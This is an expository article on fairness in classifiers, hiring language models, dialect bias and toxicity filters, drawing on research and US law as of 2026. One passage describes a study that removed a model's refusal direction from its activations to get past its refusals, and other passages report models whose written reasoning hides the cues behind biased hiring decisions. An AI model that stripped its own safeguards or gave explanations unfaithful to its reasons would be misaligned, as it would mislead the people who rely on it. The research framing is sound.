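| Customer | leaves the company | marital status | 49% | 84% | 0.80 | 0.79 | 100% |

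The constraint brought the groups closer together in three datasets and moved them slightly further apart in the other two. Lipton and colleagues discuss only Credit as an exception, but the ratio also fell for Income in their own figures. They attribute such failures to the method's approximations and don't draw conclusions from them about blind rules in general.

That caution seems right, at least for Income. Zafar and colleagues used a larger version of the same income data and reported nearly equal rates at a modest loss of accuracy. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. The results for separate thresholds are more consistent, since these thresholds came at least as close to parity as the constrained classifier in every dataset. On Income, even they reached only 53 percent, because few people's outcomes could be changed at that level of accuracy.

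### Why separate thresholds are at least as accurate

The advantage of separate thresholds follows from a short argument. Let p be the probability that an applicant is qualified, given everything in the application and the applicant's group. Accepting an applicant raises expected accuracy if p is above 0.5 and lowers it if p is below 0.5. A rule's expected accuracy is therefore, up to a constant and a change of scale, the sum of p − 0.5 over everyone it accepts.

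Take any blind rule, and suppose it accepts 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men. A second rule accepts the 30 women and the 40 men with the highest p, which is the same as setting a separate threshold for each group. Wherever the two rules disagree about women, the second rule replaces one woman with another whose p is at least as high, and the same holds for men. The acceptance rates stay the same, so the second rule meets the target equally well. It is also at least as accurate, and the two are equally accurate only if they accept essentially the same people.

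The argument holds for any pair of acceptance rates, so it covers even targets below full parity. An employer can also promise that no member of the disadvantaged group will lose a place because of the target. This promise caps that group's threshold, but the best rule still consists of two thresholds.

Lipton and colleagues find the thresholds by starting from the most accurate decisions and reversing them one at a time. Rejecting a man with p = 0.9 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.8, compared with only 0.02 for a man with p = 0.51. They rank every possible reversal by how much it narrows the gap per unit of accuracy lost, and work down the list until they meet the target. The reversals always affect the weakest accepted men and the strongest rejected women. A blind rule can't identify these people, so it reverses the decisions on applicants with similar features.

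The proof assumes that the decision maker knows each p exactly. Lipton and colleagues also note that the results don't directly apply to some kinds of parity, such as equality of opportunity, which compares only the qualified members of each group.

### When other features reveal the group

A group-blind classifier can still use group membership if other features reveal it for everyone. For example, an application form might not ask for sex but require every applicant to give a title, "Mr" or "Ms". If x is the features on the form, z is sex and g is the function that reads sex off the title, then z = g(x). Any rule f(x, z) that uses sex can therefore be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which formally does not. A sufficiently flexible model will learn such a function because using it is the most accurate way to meet the target.

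Lipton and colleagues argue that the rewritten rule deserves as much legal suspicion as the original, because it treats every applicant as the original does. They also point out that a developer who has to meet a target with a blind classifier has an incentive to collect more features that predict group membership, even if they have no bearing on the job, because these can improve the classifier's results.

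### What the best blind rule looks like

Lipton and colleagues drew their conclusions about proxies mainly from experiments with one method. Later theory shows that, for demographic parity, a better blind method would not have avoided the problem.

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, constructed blind scoring rules that give both groups exactly the same distribution of scores. Roughly speaking, the rules assign each person to the group their features resemble more, rank people by predicted merit within each of these apparent groups, and give equal ranks equal scores. Chzhen and Schreuder argued against using such rules in practice, because the rules would treat a member of a disadvantaged minority who resembles the majority as part of the majority, which could leave that person worse off than with no correction.

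They also showed the limits of scoring people with a weighted sum of their features. Suppose that the features follow bell curves in both groups, but with different averages and a wider spread in one group. Any weighted sum that gives people different scores will then have a wider spread in that group too, so the scores can have the same distribution in both groups only if everybody gets the same score. Classifiers like those of Zafar and colleagues can still equalise acceptance rates in this situation, but only at a particular cutoff.

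Chzhen and Schreuder left open whether a better blind rule existed. Divol and Gaucher answered the question in 2024 by characterising the best one. For a yes-or-no decision with two groups, and setting aside ties, the most accurate blind rule with equal acceptance rates has this form:

accept if merit ≥ y + κ × Δ

Δ = P(man | features) / share of men − P(woman | features) / share of women

Merit is the applicant's chance of being qualified, predicted from the features alone, and y is the cutoff the firm would use without a target. Δ is positive if the features are more typical of men, negative if more typical of women, and zero if equally typical of both. The constant κ is just large enough to equalise the rates.

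The rule for choir singers is an example, with y = 3.45 and κ = 1.33. If the firm in that example could see each person's sex, Δ would be 2 for every man and −2 for every woman, so the formula would give men and women different cutoffs.

For yes-or-no decisions, Divol and Gaucher also proved a result about what they call envy. An applicant has reason for envy if they lose their place because of the target while someone from the same group, whom the firm would have rejected without the target, gets in. If no applicant's features reveal their group with certainty, the target either only adds acceptances, only removes them, or creates envy within a group. A firm with a fixed number of jobs can't only add or only remove acceptances, so whenever the target changes its decisions, some applicants will have reason for envy.

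A firm that can accept more people can meet the constraint without rejecting certain applicants it would otherwise have accepted. In one version of Zafar and colleagues' method, the developer specifies which people the constraint must not cause the classifier to reject. When they protected members of the advantaged group this way, the classifiers accepted more people from both groups but were less accurate than classifiers without this protection at the same ratio of acceptance rates.

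The best blind rule can also reject an applicant when a firm is lenient but accept the same applicant when the firm is strict. With an ordinary cutoff, anyone who fails a lenient standard also fails a strict one. Under the blind rule, however, raising y can change κ, and an applicant whose features look male may gain more from a smaller κ than they lose from the higher y. Divol and Gaucher show how to construct such cases. In these cases, a firm can't compute one fair score for everybody and then choose any cutoff, because some cutoffs would not give the best available rule.

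### Partial targets

Few organisations insist on exact parity. In 2026, Generali Lince and colleagues studied a looser target for predictions on a continuous scale, such as a student's expected grade. Instead of requiring parity, they penalise departures from it, with a weight λ that the developer chooses. For the two penalties they analysed, loosening the target weakens the proxy's influence but doesn't remove it, because the best blind prediction still depends on both predicted merit and Δ.

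The two penalties affect individuals very differently. Under both, the method matches people whose features point to one group with people whose features point to the other, and may then move their predictions towards each other. For example, a matched pair might have predictions of 60 and 40 and features that point to their groups equally strongly, so that Δ is 1 for one person and −1 for the other.

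One penalty grows with the distance between the two groups' predictions. With λ = 1, it moves the two people's predictions to 53.3 and 46.7, and as λ grows both approach 50. If Δ were 2 for the first person, that person's prediction would move twice as far as the other's. The penalty therefore changes predictions more for people whose features are more typical of their group, and it doesn't change them for people whose features are equally typical of both groups.

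The other penalty counts how many people receive predictions that have no match in the other group, and ignores how far apart the predictions are. Moving 60 and 40 slightly closer together does not reduce this penalty, so the method either merges them completely or leaves them alone. It would merge this pair only if λ exceeded 200, but a pair at 52 and 48 only needs a λ above 8. At λ = 100, the closer pair would therefore meet at 50 while the other stayed unchanged. Generali Lince and colleagues link the first approach to egalitarian ideas of fairness, in which everybody shares the adjustment, and the second to sufficientarian ones, which aim to secure equality for as many people as possible.

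Their experiments are more favourable to blind rules than those of Lipton and colleagues. The tasks were to predict first-year grades for 20,649 American law students and violent crime rates for 1,994 communities. With the distance-based penalty, their blind method achieved nearly as good a trade-off between accuracy and parity as methods with access to race. The method can also correct the output of an existing model, which answers another of Lipton and colleagues' objections, that a constraint imposed during training distorts the model's probabilities and makes its outputs impossible to interpret. Because the original predictions remain available, the developer can see how far the correction has moved each one. The correction still treats people according to which group they resemble, even if the average loss is small.

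### The case for blind rules

Supporters of blind rules can accept this mathematics and still make their main argument, which is that the better alternative may be illegal. Zafar and colleagues designed their method for employers who face legal claims both for using race or sex in a decision and for making decisions with very unequal results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than black ones. The Court left employers free to consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that disparate learning processes fit this distinction quite well, since they use group membership to design the rule and not to decide individual cases. They also note that lawyers disagree about whether every formula that includes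 group membership counts as unlawful disparate treatment.

Decision makers often don't know which group an applicant belongs to. Applicants may decline to state their race, and a firm that buys a classifier from a vendor may have no way to give it that information. Separate thresholds are then impossible, and the realistic options are a blind rule with a target or a blind rule without one. A disparate learning process still needs group membership for the people in its training data, so this defence works only if somebody has collected it.

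Separate thresholds also depend on good estimates. The proof that they are optimal assumes each applicant's p is known, but a firm has to estimate it, and Lipton and colleagues warn that small or unrepresentative samples can make this difficult. If a firm has records of only 40 past applicants from some group, its threshold for that group may be far off. Blind rules have this problem too, because the best of them needs estimates of both merit and group membership.

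Thresholds have a practical advantage because a manager or a judge can look at two cutoffs and discuss whether the difference between them is acceptable. The constant c in a covariance constraint is harder to assess, since neither the employer nor a rejected applicant can easily tell from it who will be worse off because of the target.

### US employment and lending law in 2026

The legal argument for blind rules rests on two parts of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. One forbids employers to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. The other, on disparate impact, lets employees challenge a policy that puts one group at a significant disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. The employer can reply that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose, and the employees then have to show that a less discriminatory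 alternative exists.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the office argued the guidelines push employers towards decisions based on race. The office would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, and employees can still bring disparate-impact claims, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991.

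The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, has been moving to withdraw its own guidance. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, presumably the 1978 guidelines that contain the 80 percent rule. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that the agency voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records.

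Using group membership openly has also become riskier. Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance* reports that the commission rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans on the grounds that it was inconsistent with Title VII. An employer who sets a lower threshold for one group can no longer cite that guidance in its defence.

A blind classifier with a parity target looks less attractive in this legal climate than it did when Zafar and colleagues proposed it. Employers have less reason to fear a federal case over unequal hiring rates, so they have less need for a target. An employer that adopts one anyway has to explain why it used race or sex to choose the weights, and the records of this disparate learning process could serve as evidence of intentional discrimination through proxies. Without a target, a blind classifier may still reproduce any bias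 in its training data.

Such bias may also become harder to notice. The EEOC voted to propose ending the reports in which employers disclose their workforce demographics, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*. Firms could still collect the data, but fewer may do so if the government stops asking for it.

Lending falls under a separate statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, marital status and several other characteristics. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to stop recognising disparate-impact claims under this Act too. The Act's regulations also forbid most lenders to ask applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgages. For a car loan or a credit card, a lender therefore usually can't set separate thresholds for different groups, and it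 can train a disparate learning process on its own records only if it first guesses each borrower's group from proxies such as surname and address.

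## Language models that judge people from indirect cues

Employers increasingly use large language models to screen résumés. Developers train these models not to discriminate, and employers can also instruct them not to or remove applicants' names. But preference training rewards replies that look fair to raters, and raters can spot bias most easily when a prompt names a group. A model could therefore learn to be careful when a prompt mentions race, yet still judge people by a college, hobby or dialect correlated with race.

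There is plenty of evidence that models respond to such proxies, but few studies have tested whether anti-bias training makes them do so more.

### Résumés with company context

In early tests of hiring bias in language models, researchers changed only the name and pronouns on a résumé and found that a short instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all the difference in treatment. Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated this kind of test in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* and then made it more realistic.

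The researchers took 111 real résumés for jobs in information technology and gave each a name and pronouns that suggested a black or white man or woman. They then asked language models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a brief reminder of the law to a long statement about equal opportunity. One instruction explicitly prohibited both favouring disadvantaged groups and discriminating against them. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller open models from Google and Mistral.

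When the prompt contained little besides the résumé, interview rates barely differed by race or gender. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job's location and text from the company's careers page. With Meta's text, the gap between black and white applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral's model, and to between 6 and 9 points for the three commercial models. Averaged over the four instructions, the largest gap in any setting was 12 points. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black applicants over white ones and women over men.

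It isn't clear why the instructions stopped working. Karvonen and Marks suspected the diversity language on Meta's page was the cause, but deleting it left the gaps about the same size, and text from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps. Asking the commercial models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision made the gap disappear, but it returned when the prompt also limited acceptance to the top 10 percent of candidates.

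Part of the explanation may be that the simple test was too easy to pass. Mistral's model accepted 87 percent of applicants in the simple setting and only 40 percent in the realistic one, and a preference can't show among applicants who would all be accepted anyway. But if race changes the odds of acceptance by a constant factor, the lower acceptance rate would widen a 2-point gap to only about 4 points, well short of 11.

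The direction of the gaps suggests overcorrection. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) raises the same possibility for older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which were 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. Most of those models also recommended slightly lower pay for women. A model that had learned to avoid only the most recognisable kind of discrimination might behave this way, but neither study tests that explanation. Karvonen and Marks included an anti-bias instruction in every realistic prompt, so their results can't show whether the instruction, the models' earlier training or something else caused the gaps.

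### College affiliations and written reasoning

The names in these tests made race and gender fairly obvious. To hide race, Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added one line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni tech network. The college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The four colleges have broadly similar standing, and each historically black college is in the same city as one of the mostly white ones.

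The open models favoured applicants from the black colleges. Gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and another with selective hiring at General Motors. A college can also signal other things, such as prestige. The best evidence that race was responsible is that the gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralised race inside the models, using a method built from names rather than colleges.

An employer would not have noticed the bias from reading the models' explanations. Wherever a model showed a significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched its written reasoning by keyword and had GPT-4o review it, and they found no mention of race or gender. They also found none when they examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet, using its longer reasoning mode, changed its decision when the name changed. In one pair of résumés that were identical except for the name, the model recommended interviewing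 "Tamika Williams" for her long experience despite some formatting problems, but rejected "Todd Baker" partly because of the formatting and his military background. Findings like this have led other researchers to automate the search for biases that models don't state.

### Neutralising race and gender inside the model

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, and that moving an activation along a concept's direction strengthens or weakens that concept. Karvonen and Marks used these directions to remove race and gender from the model's decision in four steps.

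1. They ran the model on invented decision scenarios about black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. They did the same for men and women.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, divided each number by how much it normally varies, and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction u for race and another for gender, at every layer.
3. They measured how far each group's average lies along u and took the midpoint, b.
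4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v·u is the activation's position along the direction u. If the average position is 6 for white people and 2 for black people, the midpoint is 4. An activation at 5.5 moves back by 1.5 and one at 3 moves forward by 1, so both end up at 4. Their components perpendicular to u stay the same.

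The edit brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked on résumés and colleges that weren't used to find the directions. Unlike a blind classifier with a parity target, the edited model has no target that a proxy could help it meet. The model can still give weight to a college's prestige, but the college has much less influence as a clue to race.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral's model and 3.7 points for the smaller of the two Gemma 3 models. That Gemma model also accepted 67 percent of applicants in the realistic setting, up from 53.5 percent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but the edit must have changed something else as well. Even if race and gender gaps of 12 points each had closed entirely by raising the less favoured groups, the overall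 rate would have risen by only 12 points, not 13.5.

Only someone with access to a model's internals can make this edit, so employers who use a commercial model through its provider can't. Karvonen and Marks tested two races and two genders, and their prompts mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that a real employer would include.

### Anonymised résumés in Singapore

The college test added one proxy at a time. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied the mixture of small clues that anonymised résumés often contain. They collected 100 job descriptions from Singapore, generated a plain résumé for each, and made 40 versions of every résumé by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. They then tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the resulting 4,100 résumés,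 none of which included a name.

The models could easily identify the ethnicity and gender each résumé was meant to suggest. Their F1 scores, which measure accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, were at least 0.92 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. They inferred ethnicity from the languages listed. When Tan and colleagues removed these along with the other clues, the ethnicity score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Identifying gender took several clues. The same model scored 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 after activities were added, 0.86 after volunteering was also added and 0.98 after hobbies were too. In Singapore, 32 professionals did about as well as the models, so the clues were probably more obvious than those on many real résumés.

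In one test, the models compared each version with the plain résumé for the same job. For occupations with a balanced workforce, the Chinese versions won 65 percent of the time, the Caucasian ones 61 percent, the Malay ones 59 percent and the Indian ones 58 percent. The extra information helped every group. In another test, the models scored each résumé separately, and Tan and colleagues counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. Chinese men came first overall in both tests. Indian applicants did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring.

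Some of these clues may reflect ability. For example, the résumés of Chinese men listed a robotics club, which suggests technical interest. Tan and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on four of the models, in which the résumés differed only in the languages listed and no job required a particular language. The Chinese version still won most often in all four. The gap between the best and worst language was 13.3 points for GPT-5 mini but only 0.8 points for a Mistral model. An employer in Singapore might still value Mandarin without asking for it, so this test doesn't completely isolate the effect of ethnicity.

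The models favoured applicants from the Chinese majority, which is evidence against a simple theory of overcorrection. If training had taught models to reward any sign of belonging to a minority, Malay and Indian applicants should have gained most. The prompts contained no anti-bias instruction, and developers may have paid more attention to race in America than to ethnicity in Singapore. Ordinary associations in the training text could explain the ranking without any outcome target.

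Asking the models for reasons didn't reliably reduce the gap between the best- and worst-placed groups. When they had to write two or three sentences before deciding, the average gap rose slightly, from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring, though neither change was statistically significant. The gap shrank for about half of the models and grew for the rest. One likely reason is that a written explanation doesn't have to describe what drove the decision. A model can find something to praise or criticise in almost any résumé, as Claude did with Tamika Williams and Todd Baker.

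### African American English

A model can also infer race from the way someone writes. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people hear the same message in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English, and a random sample of 2,000 unpaired tweets in the two dialects. They asked 12 models to complete sentences such as "A person who says ... tends to be" and compared the probabilities of different adjectives.

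When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-4's strongest associations were all positive, including "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". When the prompt contained only text in African American English, its strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7 percent of the speakers of African American English and 62.1 percent of the others. Among defendants found guilty of murder, they sentenced 27.7 percent of the speakers of African American English to death, compared with 22.8 percent of the others.

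Later work has found similar bias in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated tweets in standard English more favourably, and the difference generally grew when a model saw both versions at once, as it would when ranking candidates. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended the method to judgements about housing and to two varieties of Nigerian English. They found bias related to both race and the variety's prestige.

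Kondapally and colleagues report that naming the dialect often made the ratings worse, and they present this as contrary to one of Hofmann and colleagues' findings. The two results may not conflict, because the studies named different things. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans, whereas Kondapally and colleagues told the model that a tweet was in African American Vernacular English. Models may have learned to speak well of African Americans but still rate the dialect poorly.

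Training can also penalise a dialect directly. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models, which predict people's choices in preference training, tend to give lower scores to text in African American English. Toxicity filters have a similar problem. A model could therefore learn a bias against the dialect from people's ratings of its replies, without using the dialect as a proxy for race.

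### Preferences behind a refusal

Many models refuse to answer when asked directly which group is most likely to commit a crime, and standard tests tend to count such a refusal as fair. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silenced Biases* that the refusal may only hide a preference, which they call a silenced bias.

They wrote 4,800 questions, each asking the model to choose one of ten groups, such as ten nationalities or religions. Some questions were about admirable roles, some about criminal ones, and some about neutral activities such as drinking water. To get past the model's refusals, they found the direction that separates its activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones, and removed it. The arithmetic is close to Karvonen and Marks's, but it suppresses refusal instead of race.

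In five of the ten models tested, the share of questions with a usable answer rose from between 13 and 49 percent to at least 94 percent. All ten models showed significant preferences for some answers over others. In one example, when asked which prisoner was likely to reoffend, Llama 3.1 8B chose "Black" about 56 percent of the time, compared with the 10 percent expected from an even split among ten options.

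We can't infer from these figures how a model would treat a real applicant. The questions require an answer when the sensible reply is that there isn't one, so even a weak association can decide most of the choices. The edit might also distort the answers. Himelstein and colleagues found that it barely changed scores on an established bias test, but it had also hardly reduced refusals on that test (from 73 to 69 percent), so the result is weak evidence against distortion.

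The questions name the groups, so they don't involve proxies. But an anonymised résumé gives a model no reason to refuse. If refusal is all that keeps a preference from affecting the output, the preference could affect a decision about that résumé. Himelstein and colleagues warn that this could happen to users whose group a model can infer, but they didn't test it or compare models from before and after safety training.

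### The same model before and after training

Researchers would have to compare a model with and without anti-bias training to show that the training strengthens proxies. Three studies come close to this comparison, and the gap between direct and indirect tests grew in all three.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had been trained on human feedback. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) followed two small Llama 3.2 models through alignment training, the stage meant to make a model helpful and harmless. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison in *Aligned but Blind*, using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 before and after such training. In the direct test, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, black goes with "revolver" and white with "wallet". In the indirect test, they asked it to pair the words itself. An unbiased model would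 make the stereotyped pairing half the time.

| Study | Measure | Direct test | Indirect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | favourability of stereotypes, from −2 to 2 | −0.2 before, 1.0 after | −1.1 before, −1.0 after |
| *Explicit vs. Implicit* | strength of stereotypes | fell, to near zero in the larger model | stable |
| Sun and colleagues | stereotyped responses | 49.6% before, 8.1% after | 64.1% before, 91.4% after |

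In the first two studies, the gap between direct and indirect bias grew because direct bias shrank while indirect bias stayed about the same. That is a reason to distrust direct tests, but it doesn't mean that training pushed the models towards proxies. GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in ways other than human feedback, such as its training data.

Only Sun and colleagues found that the indirect bias itself increased, and their result may have little to do with proxies for race, because "black" and "white" are also colours. When they examined smaller Llama 3 models internally, the trained version treated the two words mainly as colours in the pairing task, whereas the untrained version was about equally likely to treat them as colours or as races. They argue that safety training had no effect because the model didn't treat the subject as race. They count the pairings as biased because a reader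 could plausibly take them as racial, but a model that links the colour black with guilt won't necessarily reject a black applicant.

Kondapally and colleagues targeted the proxy itself by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American English the same ratings as its standard English equivalent. When the model was shown the two versions side by side, the difference in ratings was smaller than before fine-tuning for four traits and larger for eight, although most of the changes were small. Targeting the dialect directly therefore didn't reliably remove its influence, at least in one small model.

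None of these comparisons involves hiring. Researchers could test hiring directly by giving the same anonymised résumés to a model before and after anti-bias training and measuring how much weight each version puts on an applicant's college or languages. Until someone does this, the claim that anti-bias training makes models rely more on proxies when making decisions about people is plausible but has little direct support.

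Sun and colleagues took the opposite approach to Karvonen and Marks and made race more prominent inside the model. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 431 examples that treat "black" and "white" as racial terms, and its stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3 to 42.4 percent. Both remedies make sense if a trained model adjusts its answer whenever it recognises race. The adjustment counters a stereotype in a word-pairing task but can favour one group in a decision about a résumé. Consistent with this, when Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained 70-billion-parameter model made the stereotyped pairing only 38.5 percent of the time, less often than chance.

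## Toxicity filters that penalize identity words and dialect

Toxicity filters, which online platforms use to find abusive posts, also disadvantage speakers of African American English. A filter gives each post a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the platform removes posts that score above a threshold or sends them to a human moderator.

Developers train a toxicity filter on posts that people have labelled toxic or harmless. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of the discussion.

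The filter has only the text as input. The speaker, the recipient and the intent are hidden variables that often determine whether a post is abusive. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about a chat, which is alarming from an unknown adult but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present. The platform's target outcome is little abuse, and the proxies available to the filter are words and grammar common in toxic posts.

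### How a harmless word gains weight

In the Wikipedia data, about 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. On average, 960 of every 10,000 comments would be toxic, and 29 of those would contain "gay". Another 21 comments would contain the word and be harmless. A filter based only on the word's presence would therefore give a comment containing it a 29 in 50, or 58 percent, chance of being toxic.

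A simple filter that treats each word as separate evidence adds up weights:

log-odds of toxicity = −2.24 + 2.55 (if the comment contains "gay") + the weights of its other words

The starting value of −2.24 corresponds to a 9.6 percent chance. The weight of 2.55 is the logarithm of 12.8, because "gay" is 12.8 times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones. In the sentence "I am a gay man", the other words barely lower the total. Dixon and colleagues used a neural network that could in principle use context, but it had seen too few harmless uses of the word to learn to distinguish them from toxic ones.

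The word gains this weight even if the platform has no target, because it helps predict the labels. The target matters when the platform chooses the threshold. If a missed toxic comment is as bad as a wrongful removal, the platform should remove any comment scoring above 0.5. If a missed comment is three times as bad, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The table applies both thresholds to other words in the Wikipedia data.

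| Word | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Chance that a comment with the word is toxic | Enough for removal by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% | at both thresholds |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% | only at 0.25 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% | only at 0.25 |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% | no |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% | no |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% | no |

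A stricter target doesn't change the filter's weights, but it makes more words enough to trigger removal. In the hiring example, by contrast, choir singing had no weight until the firm set a target.

Features of a dialect gain weight in the same way. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that raters had labelled 71 percent of the tweets in African American English as toxic in one dataset and 97 percent in another. Features that mark the dialect, such as the missing "is" in "She at work", then predict the toxic label, even though adding "is" wouldn't change the sentence's meaning.

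### Balancing the examples of identity words

Dixon and colleagues measured the effect of identity words by inserting 51 of them into template sentences, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". Half of the resulting 77,000 test sentences were toxic. A filter without this bias would make mistakes equally often for every identity word.

The researchers then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, choosing ones that contained the words most over-represented in toxic comments. The differences between words in the false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences that the filter flagged) shrank by 29 percent in total. Adding the same number of random passages didn't reduce them. On ordinary comments, the filter did almost as well as before, with an AUC of 0.959 instead of 0.960.

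This suggests that much of the weight on identity words was a shortcut. The template sentences contain enough information to classify them correctly, so a filter trained on better data can stop penalising identity words without missing more abuse.

### Dialect in labelled tweets

Two studies from 2019 showed that filters had a similar problem with dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used datasets. One, from 2017, has about 25,000 tweets found with a list of terms from a hate-speech database. The other, from 2018, has about 100,000 tweets and was designed to be more representative. Neither records the tweeters' race, so the researchers estimated each tweet's dialect from its words.

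In the 2017 dataset, a tweet's estimated probability of being in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". A filter trained on these labels wrongly called 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English (English typical of white users). For a filter trained on the 2018 dataset, with the label "abusive", the corresponding error rates were 26.0 percent for African American English and 4.5 percent for white-aligned English.

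The 2017 filter's overall accuracy hid the problem. Accuracy was higher for African American English (94.3 percent) than for white-aligned English (87.5 percent), because raters had labelled nearly all the tweets in African American English as offensive, and a filter could match those labels by flagging almost all of them.

Sap and colleagues also gave examples from Perspective, a filter that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw offered to other websites. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, a score of 95 percent.

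Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained simple filters on five datasets for *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019). They then ran the filters on 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was typical of black neighbourhoods and 14.5 million by users whose language was typical of white ones. The filters assigned labels such as sexism, harassment and hate speech to tweets from the first group 1.4 to 2.7 times as often as to tweets from the second. The racism label didn't follow this pattern, but the filters rarely used it for either group.

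Some of this gap comes from particular words. A reclaimed spelling of the n-word, for example, was 15 times as common in the black-aligned tweets. When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained it, most gaps shrank and two, both for hate speech, reversed. In one of the reversals, the filter trained on the 2017 dataset labelled 64.5 percent of the white-aligned tweets as hate speech and 57.8 percent of the black-aligned ones.

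Individual words don't explain the whole difference, though. Among tweets containing a common sexist insult, the filter trained on the 2018 dataset labelled 7.4 percent of the black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 2.7 percent of the white-aligned ones. The cause might be other features of the dialect or the subjects people tweeted about. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) found that some topics associated with African American English in the same dataset were disproportionately labelled abusive. Davidson and colleagues also couldn't rule out a real difference in the amount of abuse, because nobody had labelled the tweets they compared.

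### Telling annotators the likely dialect

Sap and colleagues then tested whether prompting annotators to consider dialect or race changed their judgments. They asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them and whether it could offend anyone. Some workers saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and some were told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often they answered yes for tweets in African American English.

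| What the workers saw | Could offend anyone | Offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All these reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on what the workers themselves found offensive. These results are direct evidence that revealing a hidden variable can reduce the penalty on its proxy.

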